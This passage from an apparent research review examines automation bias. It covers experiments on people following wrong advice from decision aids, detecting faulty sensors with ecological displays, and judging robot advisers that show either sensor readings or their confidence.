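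Skitka concludes from the three scenarios that people make commission errors because they fail to look, not because they discount what they see. The scenarios support the narrower claim that people can weigh two conflicting sources sensibly when they are given both, along with reliability figures, and have nothing else to do. Researchers needed a record of what people looked at to find out what they do while working with an aid.

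### People who looked and still followed the aid

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) obtained such a record by hiding the instruments. Participants supervised a simulated space capsule's life-support system, which controlled oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine malfunctions could occur, including a blocked valve, a leaking valve and a defective sensor. When one occurred, an alarm light came on and the aid displayed a diagnosis. The participant then had to order the right repair, which took 60 seconds. After a wrong order, the alarm stayed on and the participant had to control the system by hand until the right repair was complete.

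Participants could check a diagnosis by looking at tank levels, valve flows and graphs of recent values. Each stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. Each malfunction had its own pattern of symptoms, so the researchers could work out in advance which readings were necessary to confirm a diagnosis. Simple faults required two readings, and harder ones required three or four. The most complex required two readings and two control actions, which tested how the system responded. The researchers measured checking mainly by the share of these necessary steps that a participant completed between the alarm and the first repair order.

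The first experiment involved 56 engineering students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of it. One version gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student approved. All the students had several hours of training and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told the aided groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

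The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth wrongly. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

According to the logs, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other seven had skipped at least one necessary step. At least 31% of the students who made a complete check therefore still followed the wrong diagnosis (11 of 35, assuming all 24 students who caught the error had also made a complete check).

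While the aid was right, students who later caught its error spent about as long on each reading as those who later missed it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, while the others kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed the error looked at the readings without taking in what they showed. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because noticing a contradiction may itself make people slow down.

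A second experiment examined this more directly, with 88 engineering students and only the most automated version of the aid. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was wrong. They then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings were related.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not completed the check. Four had opened all the necessary readings but couldn't recall them correctly. Three of these four reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, although the reading they had opened was much lower. Only one student knew of all the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar trouble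 recalling the readings.

These answers make it unlikely that many students knowingly overruled the instruments, but they are weaker evidence of when the mistake occurred. A student may have misread the flow at the time, or read it correctly and later remembered a value that fitted the accepted diagnosis, as the pilots remembered cues that had not been there. Either way, a log of the readings a student opened would overstate how much evidence the student was using, and records of eye movements could do the same.

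Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which a person follows an aid without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the aid anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with excessive deference to the machine. By these definitions, six of the eleven students showed the weak form and one showed the strong form. The remaining four fit neither definition. They opened the right readings but apparently never noticed the contradiction, so an instruction to check would not have helped them.

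### How earlier experience and the kind of failure matter

In the second life-support experiment, half of the students met their first wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and nine of these 44 (20%) followed it. The other half had already met one at the start, and only two of those 44 (5%) followed the later one. A single early failure also led students to check more. When the aid was right, those who had experienced one completed 97% of the necessary checking steps, compared with 92% for the others, and this difference persisted even as their trust in the aid recovered.

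Skitka's students met twelve failures each, and the early ones may have put them on guard against the rest, so an average over all the failures can hide how people respond to the first. To avoid this problem, *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) examined the first failure after repeated exposure to an aid that worked correctly. It also compared incorrect advice with missing advice. In the paper's terms, incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while a poor response to missing advice reflects complacency, or too little monitoring.

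A person given wrong advice has to reject an answer that is already on the screen, while a person given no advice has to produce an answer unaided and, if the alarm is missing too, notice the problem first. The other experiments suggest that wrong advice is harder to overcome, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Failure of the aid | Failures per person | Caught with the aid | Caught without an aid |
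|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge task, 80 students | Missing alert | 6 | 59% | 97% |
| Gauge task, 80 students | Wrong instruction | 6 | 35% | Not applicable |
| Gauge task, one- and two-person crews | Missing alert | 6 | 69% | Not tested |
| Gauge task, one- and two-person crews | Wrong instruction | 6 | 46% | Not applicable |
| Life support, experiment 1 | Wrong diagnosis | 1 | 57% | 93% |
| Life support, experiment 2, no earlier failure | Wrong diagnosis | 1 | 80% | Not tested |
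| Life support, experiment 2, after an earlier failure | Wrong diagnosis | 1 more | 95% | Not tested |

In the first life-support experiment, the researchers removed the aid after the wrong diagnosis, and the students diagnosed six more faults by themselves. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that in the opening part of the experiment, when they also worked without the aid and got 81 to 86% right. The students could still diagnose faults, even though 43% of them had just accepted a wrong diagnosis. This was an easier test than an unexpected loss of advice, however, because the students knew the aid was gone and the alarm still signaled when a fault had occurred.

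The percentages in the table vary too much to support a single estimate of how often people notice that an aid is wrong. Manzey and colleagues review two earlier experiments with versions of the life-support task, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. With only one failure per person and groups of 14 or 22, chance alone can shift a result by 20 percentage points or more.

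Evidence also conflicts on whether an aid's errors are harder to catch when it automates more of the task. In the first life-support experiment, 43% of students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, 50% when it also listed actions, and 36% when it could carry them out. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In a study that Manzey and colleagues describe, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. Inaccurate information reduced performance more when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the kind of icing, although in both cases the pilots could feel cues that contradicted the aid.

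### Whether infrequent checking is a mistake

Missing an error does not alone show that someone checked an aid too little. Checking every recommendation from a nearly perfect aid may waste a great deal of effort, and a person who sensibly checks only some of them will occasionally miss an error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring the tendency to become complacent, summarises definitions of complacency as monitoring less often than some normative rate, with failures as a result. It notes that researchers have often measured complacency simply by whether, or how quickly, people detect a failure, without establishing the right rate.

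This objection applies especially to experiments with a single failure. Suppose the best policy is to check four out of five recommendations, chosen at random. If everyone follows that policy perfectly, 20% of people will still miss the one planted error. About the same share of students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis in the second life-support experiment.

Judging whether someone checked too little requires values for the burden of checking and the harm from errors, as in the rule for when a check is worthwhile. None of these experiments specified both. In the life-support task, a wrong repair order wasted 60 seconds, plus the time for a new diagnosis. If the new diagnosis took 30 seconds and one diagnosis in 19 was wrong, checking every diagnosis would save at most 90/19, or about 5 seconds, per fault. Opening even two readings for three seconds each would take longer, so a student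 considering only time could reasonably have skipped the checks. A real crew would also consider the risk to its oxygen supply and would probably check every time. The students had instructions to check and received a flat €70, so it is unclear which standard they should have met.

In the first experiment, the students completed an average of 93.5% of the necessary checks while the aid was right. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as an efficient way to save effort. Checking fell slightly as it became more laborious, from 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults to 91% for the most complex. Students with the most automated aid mainly skipped the control actions, which took the most time. These results are consistent with people weighing the time and effort a check takes.

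The students' behavior in the gauge experiment is harder to defend on these grounds. The gauges were always visible, so checking them took only a glance. Afterwards, the students estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, although the true figure was 94%. People commonly underestimate the reliability of aids, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a paper on how reliability and difficulty affect aided decisions. The students who followed most of the wrong instructions therefore don't seem to have believed that the aid was almost always right. If they thought that about one instruction in six was wrong and knew that the gauges were always accurate, checking the gauges was surely worthwhile, provided they cared about the score.

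Overall, though, students with the aid did better than those without it, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events rather than 83.7. Someone who followed every instruction without checking the gauges would have scored 88. The aided students scored only slightly higher than that because the aid's errors that they caught barely outnumbered the mistakes they made on events it had handled correctly.

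A possible defense of infrequent checking is that the aid freed the students to concentrate on something else. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* argues in general terms that people often rely on flawed aids to save mental effort for other tasks. In the gauge experiment, however, the aided students did not follow the moving target significantly better than the unaided ones. The life-support experiment gives the argument more support, because students with the most automated aid immediately became better at a second task, recording carbon dioxide levels once a minute.

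In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier studies and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. This pattern doesn't settle the dispute, because competing tasks make errors of attention more likely but also mean that checking takes more time away from other work. Jovchevski and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias.

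The second life-support experiment found no sign that a longer run of correct diagnoses made people less careful, although it should have if they adjusted their checking to the aid's record. Among students who had not yet seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The groups are too small to rule out a modest effect, and an hour or two in a laboratory can't reproduce years of work with a reliable system.

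The defence that people are saving effort fails for those who make a complete check and still accept the wrong answer, because they have already taken the time to check. Their errors also give everyone else less reason to check, since a check that may not expose an error is less useful. In the first life-support experiment, a complete check exposed the error at most 69% of the time, although the readings unmistakably contradicted the diagnosis. In the second, where half the students had already seen the aid fail, the figure was at most 94%.

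## Experiments in which a sensor fails and the operator must notice

The pilots and students in those experiments could trust their gauges. When a sensor fails, one of the readings a person would use to check the aid is wrong, and the aid's advice may agree with that reading. Few experiments have tested this situation. Most of the experiments below come from research on displays that draw the physical relations between readings, because a single false reading can distort the whole display.

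### Drawing the relation between readings

A conventional control panel gives each sensor its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen proposed an alternative, ecological interface design, because operators of complex plants can't directly observe the properties that matter most to their goals. An ecological display shows the constraints on a process, such as the physical laws it obeys, and connects them to the equipment involved. Designers call the connection between a thing and its purpose a means-ends relation. For example, a pump is a means of producing a flow, and the flow is a means of keeping a tank full.

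Consider a water tank with sensors for the inflow, the outflow and the volume of water. In a sound tank,

rise in volume per minute = inflow − outflow.

Suppose the sensors report 10 litres a minute flowing in and 6 flowing out, while the volume grows by only 1 litre a minute. An operator with a conventional panel has to do the subtraction to notice that 3 litres a minute are missing. An ecological display could draw the expected rise beside the measured one, so the mismatch is visible at a glance.

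The mismatch could mean that the inflow sensor reads 3 litres a minute too high, that the outflow sensor reads 3 too low, or that the tank is leaking. The operator cannot distinguish a sensor fault from a real leak by comparing these three readings alone, but a comparison with another reading might help. If the tank upstream is losing 7 litres a minute, the true inflow is probably 7, which suggests that the inflow sensor is faulty.

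Operators can't use this check in a plant with too few sensors. Suppose the tank has no outflow sensor, and the computer calculates the outflow by subtracting the rise from the inflow. The true figures are 7 in, 6 out and a rise of 1, but the inflow sensor reads 10, so the computer displays an outflow of 9. The displayed inflow and outflow are both wrong, but the three figures still balance because the computer calculated the outflow from the other two.

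*Ecological Interface Design*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology (Bijsterbosch, 2015), sets out two opposing predictions about such displays. Operators may find faulty sensors more easily because they can see when a reading breaks a constraint. But they may also mistake the displayed state for the real one because the display is so easy to take in. In the tank, either can happen, depending on whether the displayed outflow is measured or calculated.

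### Too few sensors and noisy sensors

Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, tested operators on a simulated pasteurization plant. The operators used either an ecological display or a mimic display, which is a conventional diagram of the plant with the measured values shown as numbers. Sensor failures did not appear to harm steady control with either display.

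Diagnosis depended on where the ecological display got its data. Higher-order information, such as the balance in the tank, appeared to help when dedicated sensors supplied it. When the display derived this information from sensors elsewhere in the plant, operators were still better than mimic users at detecting faults and reasoning about them, but their diagnoses were less accurate. A possible reason, as in the tank example, is that when one false reading feeds several displayed values, the operator can see that something is wrong but still blame the wrong part.

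Reising and Sanderson (2004), which Bijsterbosch reviews, also used a simulated pasteurization plant, possibly with some of the same data. Operators diagnosed failures best with an ecological display and a full set of sensors. Cutting the sensors to the minimum worsened diagnosis more with the ecological display than with the conventional one, and the ecological display lost its advantage. A plant that installs an ecological display without adding sensors may therefore gain little when something fails.

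St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) studied a different problem, noise, in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*. They gradually increased the random error in selected sensors of DURESS III, a simulated process that involves heat and flowing water. At every level of noise, people with the ecological display reached their targets faster than people with a non-ecological one, and overshot them less often and for less time. St-Cyr's dissertation on the same question, *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design* (2006), used a display with one indicator per sensor as the comparison.

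These results show how well people controlled the process, but not whether they could tell a faulty sensor from a sound one. A person can control a noisy process well by ignoring the jumps, but a constant offset produces none. If each of the three tank readings has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 litre a minute, the mismatch between the expected and measured rise has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7. An inflow sensor that reads 3 litres a minute too high shifts the mismatch by 3, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 for a single set of readings. If the error instead grew by 0.1 litres a minute each month, it would take 17 months to equal one standard deviation of the ordinary mismatch. An operator used to the noise would have little reason to notice the error before then.

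The layout of a display also affects what people find. In his review, Bijsterbosch describes an experiment by Burns (2000) on a simulated coal-fired power plant with 402 variables. People detected sensor faults sooner when related readings were close together, and diagnosed them better when those readings were also shown at the same time. Ham and Yoon (2001) compared three displays for a reactor's cooling system, and operators did best with the one that explicitly showed the means-ends relations.

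Success with other kinds of fault doesn't show that operators can detect a failed sensor. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, for instance, followed people for six months as they handled routine and non-routine faults in an earlier version of DURESS, but it did not test sensor failure. The operator has to doubt part of the display when a sensor fails, but not when a tank leaks, because a leak leaves the readings accurate.

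### An aircraft in two places

Bijsterbosch's experiment created that situation in simulated air traffic control. Sixteen students and researchers in aerospace engineering, none of them professional controllers, had to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart and guide them to their exit points. An aid sometimes advised a new heading or speed for an aircraft. If the participant did not accept or reject the advice within 30 seconds, the aid carried it out automatically.

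Participants could check the advice on an ecological display called the solution space diagram, which shows the speeds and headings an aircraft can safely fly. Suppose a participant controls aircraft A, and another aircraft, B, has a circle with a radius of 5 miles around it. The two lines from A that just touch the circle form a cone. If A's velocity relative to B points into the cone, and neither aircraft changes course, A will pass within 5 miles of B.

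Controllers give instructions in ordinary speeds and headings, not relative ones, so the diagram shifts the cone by B's velocity. Two rings mark A's lowest and highest speeds, and each point between them represents a speed and heading that A could fly. Points inside any cone lead to a conflict, and the rest are safe.

Radar supplied the aircraft positions on the map, while the cones relied on ADS-B, a system in which each aircraft broadcasts its position from its own navigation equipment. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft's broadcast placed it 7.5 miles behind its radar position. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers that distance in a minute, so the error resembles a position report that arrives a minute late. Bijsterbosch based the size of the error on field studies of ADS-B.

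The false position moved the aircraft's cone and opened a gap that looked safe. The aid then advised sending another aircraft into the gap. This advice would have passed an input-output check because the advised speed and heading lay outside every cone. To find the fault, the participant had to compare the cones with the radar map. If ADS-B had also supplied the positions on the map, the map and the cones would have agreed, and comparing them would not have revealed the fault.

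Eight participants had a version of the display with explicit means-ends relations. Moving the mouse over an aircraft highlighted its cone, and clicking on a cone highlighted its aircraft, so they could see whether the cone opened towards that aircraft's position on the map. The other eight had to match cones to aircraft using the cones' directions and widths, which is difficult when cones overlap.

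### How visible the fault was

A cone's width depends on the distance d to the other aircraft in nautical miles:

width = 2 arcsin(5/d).

The same 7.5-mile error can therefore look quite different, depending on the distance and on the direction in which the false position lies. The table gives two extreme cases.

| True distance | Correct cone width | Error across the line of sight: cone swings by | Error directly away: cone narrows to |
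|---|---|---|---|
| 15 miles | 39° | 27° | 26° |
| 30 miles | 19° | 14° | 15° |
| 50 miles | 11° | 9° | 10° |
| 100 miles | 6° | 4° | 5° |

A cone that swings by 27° clearly no longer points at its aircraft, but one that has only narrowed still points the right way, so the participant has to judge that it is too narrow for the distance. Either change would be hard to see at 100 miles.

After preliminary tests, Bijsterbosch concluded that errors at long distances were practically impossible to notice by eye. The experiment therefore used aircraft within 50 miles of each other on converging tracks, where the error was easier to see than when one aircraft overtook another. Because the faults were chosen partly for being visible, people would probably be worse at detecting a random sample of real position errors.

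### Noticing a fault and finding its source

Participants thought aloud, and a detection counted only if they named the aircraft with the faulty position. In the thesis, the group with explicit links was significantly better at detecting the fault in both simple and complex traffic, and complex traffic reduced detection overall. *Ecological Interface Design* (Bijsterbosch, Borst and colleagues, 2016), a conference paper on the same experiment, also reports better detection with the links, especially in complex traffic.

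A later analysis by the Delft group found a significant difference only in complex traffic. If each person did one run in each condition, its test result corresponds to a gap of four people between the groups, either seven against three or five against one. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to groups this small, gives a 12% chance of a gap at least that large if the links made no difference. The thesis describes two rounds of runs per person, which may explain its stronger result, but the evidence still comes from only eight people in each group.

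According to Bijsterbosch, comments from both groups indicated that participants could tell something was wrong, but the group with links was better at identifying the aircraft. The links seem to have helped people trace a fault more than notice one, which fits their function of connecting a suspicious cone to its source.

Some participants noticed the error but wrongly thought the aircraft's position was off to one side of its track, which would make its cone too wide or too narrow. They judged that the advice left an inefficient margin but was still safe, so they accepted it and then adjusted the aircraft's course. They had to make further corrections later because they had not found the real fault.

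Participants often accepted wrong advice, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected it. However, the rejection rate is a poor measure of whether participants noticed the fault. They could control an aircraft by hand only after it had received advice, and many pressed "accept" or "reject" just to gain control and carry out their own plan. A participant could therefore identify the faulty aircraft and still accept the advice, so accepting wrong advice was not necessarily a sign of automation bias. Others rejected correct advice because they preferred another solution.

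Only three of the sixteen participants rejected all or nearly all of the wrong advice. Two of them had the links and mostly used them by clicking on cones. Clicking on the cones beside the advised heading is efficient because it picks out the few aircraft that could make that heading unsafe. Participants more often moved the mouse over one aircraft after another, which takes longer, especially when the aircraft are scattered across the map. Three of the eight participants with links never clicked on a cone in the measured runs.

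People who had the links tended to take longer to respond, although the difference in the thesis narrowly missed significance. They also tended to open more diagrams, partly to look for their own solutions. Faults and complex traffic lengthened response times in both groups. The extra checking may be worthwhile, but a controller has little time for it when a conflict is less than a minute away.

Participants agreed less with the advice when there was a fault, and reported a higher workload. They may have agreed less because they sensed the error. But to make the false gap work, Bijsterbosch sometimes had to script advice that broke the usual rules for which aircraft should give way, and some participants may have disliked the advice for that reason.

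The participants also had more warning than most users of a decision aid would. They knew that position reports could be wrong, had seen examples in training and encountered a fault in two of every seven runs. Some who encountered faults early became reluctant to accept advice even when the sensors worked, much as an early failure made students check more in the life-support experiment. The false-alarm rate is unknown because there is no count of how often participants blamed an aircraft that had no fault. It is therefore unclear whether the links improved sensitivity or partly made people more willing to blame an aircraft.

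### Comparing a system with a model of it

Operators can also look for failures by comparing a system with a computer model that runs in parallel. If the model predicts that a tank holds 500 litres and the sensor reports 460, something may have failed. *Effects of indicating failure odds and smoothed outputs on human failure detection* (1985) tested ways of helping people make this comparison. Showing them the estimated odds of a failure improved detection. When the outputs of both the system and the model were noisy, smoothing them before display improved detection further.

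Displaying the odds of a failure could help operators because the odds combine readings that would each seem unremarkable to a person who judged them separately. Suppose the gap between the system and the model has a standard deviation of 1 unit and averages 0 in normal operation and 2 after a failure. The chance of a failure before any readings is 1%. A gap of 2 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely after a failure as in normal operation. If the random errors are independent, one such gap raises the chance of a failure to only 7%, but a second raises it to 36% and a third to 80%.

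Smoothing also combines readings, but it delays the first sign of a sudden failure. Averaging the last four gaps halves the random variation, so a lasting shift of 2 units becomes much easier to see. Immediately after the failure, though, three of the four gaps come from normal operation, so the average has shifted by only 0.5. A single false spike of 2 units never shifts it further than that, so smoothing suits constant offsets better than spikes.

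Failure odds indicate how likely it is that something has broken, whereas displayed confidence concerns whether a particular recommendation is right. The odds also don't identify what has broken. The 40-litre gap could come from a leak, a faulty volume sensor or a mistake in the model. If the model calculates the expected volume from the measured inflow, a faulty inflow sensor would create the same gap even though the volume sensor was accurate. A slowly drifting sensor might produce no gap if engineers regularly adjusted the model to match its readings.

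Once people know that an instrument has failed, they still have to switch to another one. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, studied this switch on a simulated control panel and found that training could hinder it. One explanation is that practice makes reading the usual instrument automatic, which makes it harder to switch even to an obvious backup. Experienced operators may therefore run a plant well when its sensors work but be slow to change instruments when one fails.

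## Experiments in which the aid shows both its sensor reports and its confidence

The operators and controllers in the previous experiments saw readings but not the aid's confidence in its advice. Researchers could test fault detection more directly by showing people the sensor reports, the recommendation and the aid's confidence together, making some of the reports false, and asking which sensor, if any, had failed. They would also hide the reports from some people and the confidence from others to measure what each contributes.

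Two groups of experiments each cover part of this test. In one, a robot with a faulty camera advised people whether buildings were safe, and added either its sensor readings or its confidence, but never both. In the other, an aid showed people the conditions it had assessed, its recommendation and a chart of landing confidence, but the displayed conditions were always accurate. Neither group isolates the effects of showing readings and showing confidence, or provides hit and false-alarm rates for identifying a faulty sensor. Both groups measured how well people told wrong advice from right, and one experiment also asked people which part of the robot needed repair.

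### A robot with a faulty camera

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes an online simulation in which each participant searched a foreign town with a robot. The robot scanned each building first, using a camera to detect gunmen, a microphone to pick up conversations, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It then declared the building safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to wear protective gear. Putting the gear on took about 30 seconds, as did taking it off, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start. Each participant completed three missions of eight buildings with the same robot and, on entering each building, learned whether the robot's advice was right.

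The robot's software used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which kept a probability for each hidden danger and updated it after every reading. It then recommended the action with the best expected balance between safety and time. Half of the robots were always right. The others had a camera that could not detect gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe.

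One group of participants received only the robot's verdict. A second group also received the readings from the weapon sensor and the camera, and a third received the microphone's as well. For a fourth group, the robot gave no readings but stated its confidence, for example 78%. This figure tended to be lower when the robot was wrong, because the faulty camera sometimes contradicted another sensor and the software accounted for the conflict.

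### How often people followed the wrong advice

Wang and colleagues report how often people followed the robot overall, not how often they followed it when it was wrong, but their totals make an estimate possible. Following right advice adds to both the share of decisions that followed the robot and the share that were correct. Following wrong advice adds only to the first, and rejecting wrong advice adds only to the second. The share of wrong advice that people followed is therefore

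½ + (share followed − share correct) / (2 × share of advice that was wrong).

Participants who received only a verdict from the robot with the faulty camera followed it in 74.2% of decisions and were correct in 71.9%. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a second paper that evidently uses the same data, gives the robot's error rate as 16.7%, or 4 buildings in 24. The estimated share of wrong advice that these participants followed is then ½ + 0.023/0.333, or 57%, so they rejected an estimated 43%. The table gives the same calculation for all four displays. A hit is rejecting wrong advice, and a false alarm is rejecting right advice.

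| What the robot added to its verdict | Missions that succeeded | Correct decisions | Hit rate (estimate) | False-alarm rate (estimate) | d′ (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 72% | 43% | 22% | 0.6 |
| Two sensor readings | 43% | 74% | 41% | 19% | 0.6 |
| Three sensor readings | 94% | 87% | 67% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Its confidence | 97% | 92% | 72% | 4% | 2.3 |

These estimates are rough. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) gives the robot's accuracy as 80%, which would change the rates by up to four percentage points. The team also had to start again after a fatal mistake, which may have changed the mix of decisions. When the robot stated its confidence, 97% of missions succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with people following 28% of its wrong advice, so the true hit rate in that group may have been higher.

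The main contrast holds whatever the exact error rate. Participants who received only a verdict or two readings followed the robot more often than they were correct, so they must have followed more than half of its wrong advice. Those who received three readings or a confidence figure were correct more often than they followed the robot, so they must have rejected more than half of the wrong advice.

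The two readings were of little use because they concerned different dangers. When the weapon sensor detected nothing and the camera showed no gunmen, participants couldn't use either reading to find an error in the other. Those who had learned to distrust the camera still couldn't tell which buildings contained gunmen, so their only safe policy was to wear the gear everywhere.

Participants could compare the camera's report with the microphone's. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017) quote a message in which the camera shows no gunmen but the microphone has picked up a suspicious conversation.

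The group that received three readings and the group that received a confidence figure did significantly better than the other two groups in correct decisions and successful missions. These two groups did not differ significantly from each other, but they had 21 and 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The comparison with the other two groups also has weaknesses. The participants who received only a verdict or two readings took part in the first round of the experiment. Wang and colleagues added the other displays after finding that two readings had made little difference, so a separate batch of participants saw the more successful displays. They also removed the explicit advice about protective gear from the new messages. Eighteen people left incomplete records, all in groups that received explanations, and the people who stayed may have been more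 attentive. These differences could account for some of the large gap in correct decisions.

With the robot that was always right, every rejection was a false alarm. Participants rejected 12% of its recommendations when it stated its confidence, compared with 7% when it gave three readings or only a verdict. The difference was not significant, but a stated confidence of, for example, 78% could plausibly make people doubt correct advice.

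Wang and colleagues suggest that participants might have learned to ignore the robot whenever its confidence fell below about 75%, or to wear the gear whenever the microphone contradicted the camera. The participants themselves didn't report using either rule. Gurney and colleagues show that the questionnaire asked people to rate each sensor separately, which could have provided some evidence about suspicion of the camera. But their analysis averages those ratings with others, so it doesn't show whether people doubted the camera more than the microphone.

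### Better decisions but worse diagnosis

In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) asked about the fault directly. Sixty-one students at a US military college each completed eight missions of 15 buildings, and the robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission. The robot never showed its sensor readings. In half of the missions it stated its confidence, and in the others it gave only a verdict.

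The students had ten minutes for each mission. Putting on the gear took 40 seconds per building, so a student who wore it in all 15 would have used up the ten minutes. Each injury carried a three-minute penalty, so a student who followed all three wrong recommendations would have lost nine minutes. The students therefore had good reason to work out when the robot was wrong.

When the robot stated its confidence, correct decisions rose from 69% to 85% and the share of recommendations that students followed fell from 89% to 79%. The formula above implies that students followed nearly all of the wrong recommendations when the robot didn't state its confidence and about 35% when it did. They rejected roughly one in ten correct recommendations in both cases.

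Students rejected some of the robot's advice but caught almost none of its errors. A likely reason is that the faulty sensors made the robot miss dangers, so its errors were in calling dangerous buildings safe. Students who ignored some of its warnings to save time would have rejected only correct advice.

After each mission, the students had to name the components that needed repair. Their average score was 0.41 out of 1 when the robot gave only a verdict and 0.28 when it stated its confidence, a significant difference. The confidence figure helped students decide when to ignore the robot, but they were worse at identifying what was wrong with it.

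Wang and colleagues suggest that students who saw the confidence figure used it to guide their decisions without thinking about where the recommendation came from. Students without the figure had to work out from experience when the robot failed, and so paid more attention to the cause. Injuries may also have helped students identify the cause. Those who followed more wrong advice suffered more injuries, and being shot in a supposedly safe building may be a more memorable clue than finding a gunman there while wearing protective gear.

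The repair scores differ from ordinary hit rates because every robot had the same faulty parts, so the experiment could not measure how often students would blame a component in a robot with no faults. Students might also have carried an answer over from one mission to the next, although the researchers told them that each robot was new. This would have made the scores with and without displayed confidence more alike, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

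The students felt they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence, even though their repair scores were lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of its decisions at 3.7 when it stated its confidence and 2.8 when it didn't. In the 2016 experiment, participants who worked with the faulty robot also reported much better understanding when it stated its confidence. Wang and colleagues found this concerning because the stated confidence revealed nothing about how the robot worked.

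Trust ratings also measure fault detection poorly. Among the 105 people who worked with the faulty robot in the 2016 experiment, those who rejected a wrong recommendation and then followed the next one reported the most trust in its ability. By the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with correct decisions (0.54) than with following the robot (0.28). Gurney and colleagues found that participants who made more correct choices also rated the robot as more benevolent, even after controlling for how it explained itself and how often they followed it. A high rating may therefore come from someone who has learned when to ignore the robot, or from someone who has done well for other reasons.

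### When the robot learned from its mistakes

In half of the students' missions, the robot acknowledged each mistake and promised to update its algorithms after the mission. This made no significant difference to the students' decisions or repair scores. The robot's advice did not improve during the mission, and the next mission used a supposedly new robot, so the students never saw the promise kept.

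Gurney and colleagues describe another experiment, in which the robot did learn during a single mission of 45 locations. It used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's choices according to their results. One version of the robot gave only a verdict, a second also gave the sensor reading behind it, and a third added a description of what the robot had learned. After a mistake, for example, the third version might report that it had updated its model but would still give the same recommendation if its sensors produced the same readings again. None of the versions stated a probability.

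People who worked with the third version followed its advice significantly more often than the others did, and made significantly more correct decisions. Since both shares rose, people must have accepted more of the right advice. They also caught more of the wrong advice only if correct decisions rose more than compliance did, but Gurney and colleagues don't report the sizes of the changes. The extra compliance came mainly from people accepting advice not to wear the gear. Such advice saves time when it is right, but it is also the kind that a robot with a blind camera gets wrong.

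The descriptions of what the robot had learned could help people find a fault because they linked each mistake to the readings that produced it. They could also reassure people too much, since changing how software uses a camera doesn't repair the camera. The experiment did not test which effect was stronger, because it measured people's decisions, not their ability to name a faulty sensor.

### The conditions behind a landing recommendation

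In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Each participant saw six charts of a proposed trajectory, with safe, risky and dangerous values shaded. One chart showed landing confidence, and the others showed quantities such as heating and acceleration. The participant decided whether to land or abort, then saw the aid's recommendation and made a final decision.

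Some participants first saw the landing conditions: the positions of navigation satellites, the weather near the landing site and the angle at which the craft would enter the atmosphere. In one phase of the research, 90 people each made ten decisions with an aid that was right 60% of the time. They did not know that it failed in particular weather.

People who saw the conditions had inputs, a recommendation and a confidence chart. Everyone saw the chart, but it described the proposed landing, not the probability that the aid's recommendation was right. The sensors worked, so the experiment was more like the pump room with a wrong limit in the aid than the one with a dead sensor. It tested whether true inputs help people recognise a bad recommendation.

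Participants who saw the conditions accepted significantly less of the wrong advice. They still followed about 40% of it, although the researchers had designed the errors so that beginners could detect them.

Seeing the conditions may account for only part of the improvement. Participants who saw them also had to judge whether they were safe or risky, and then learned the aid's rating, which was always correct. If the aid rated the conditions as risky but later recommended landing, a participant could notice the contradiction without understanding dust storms or entry angles. A display that showed only the conditions might therefore help less.

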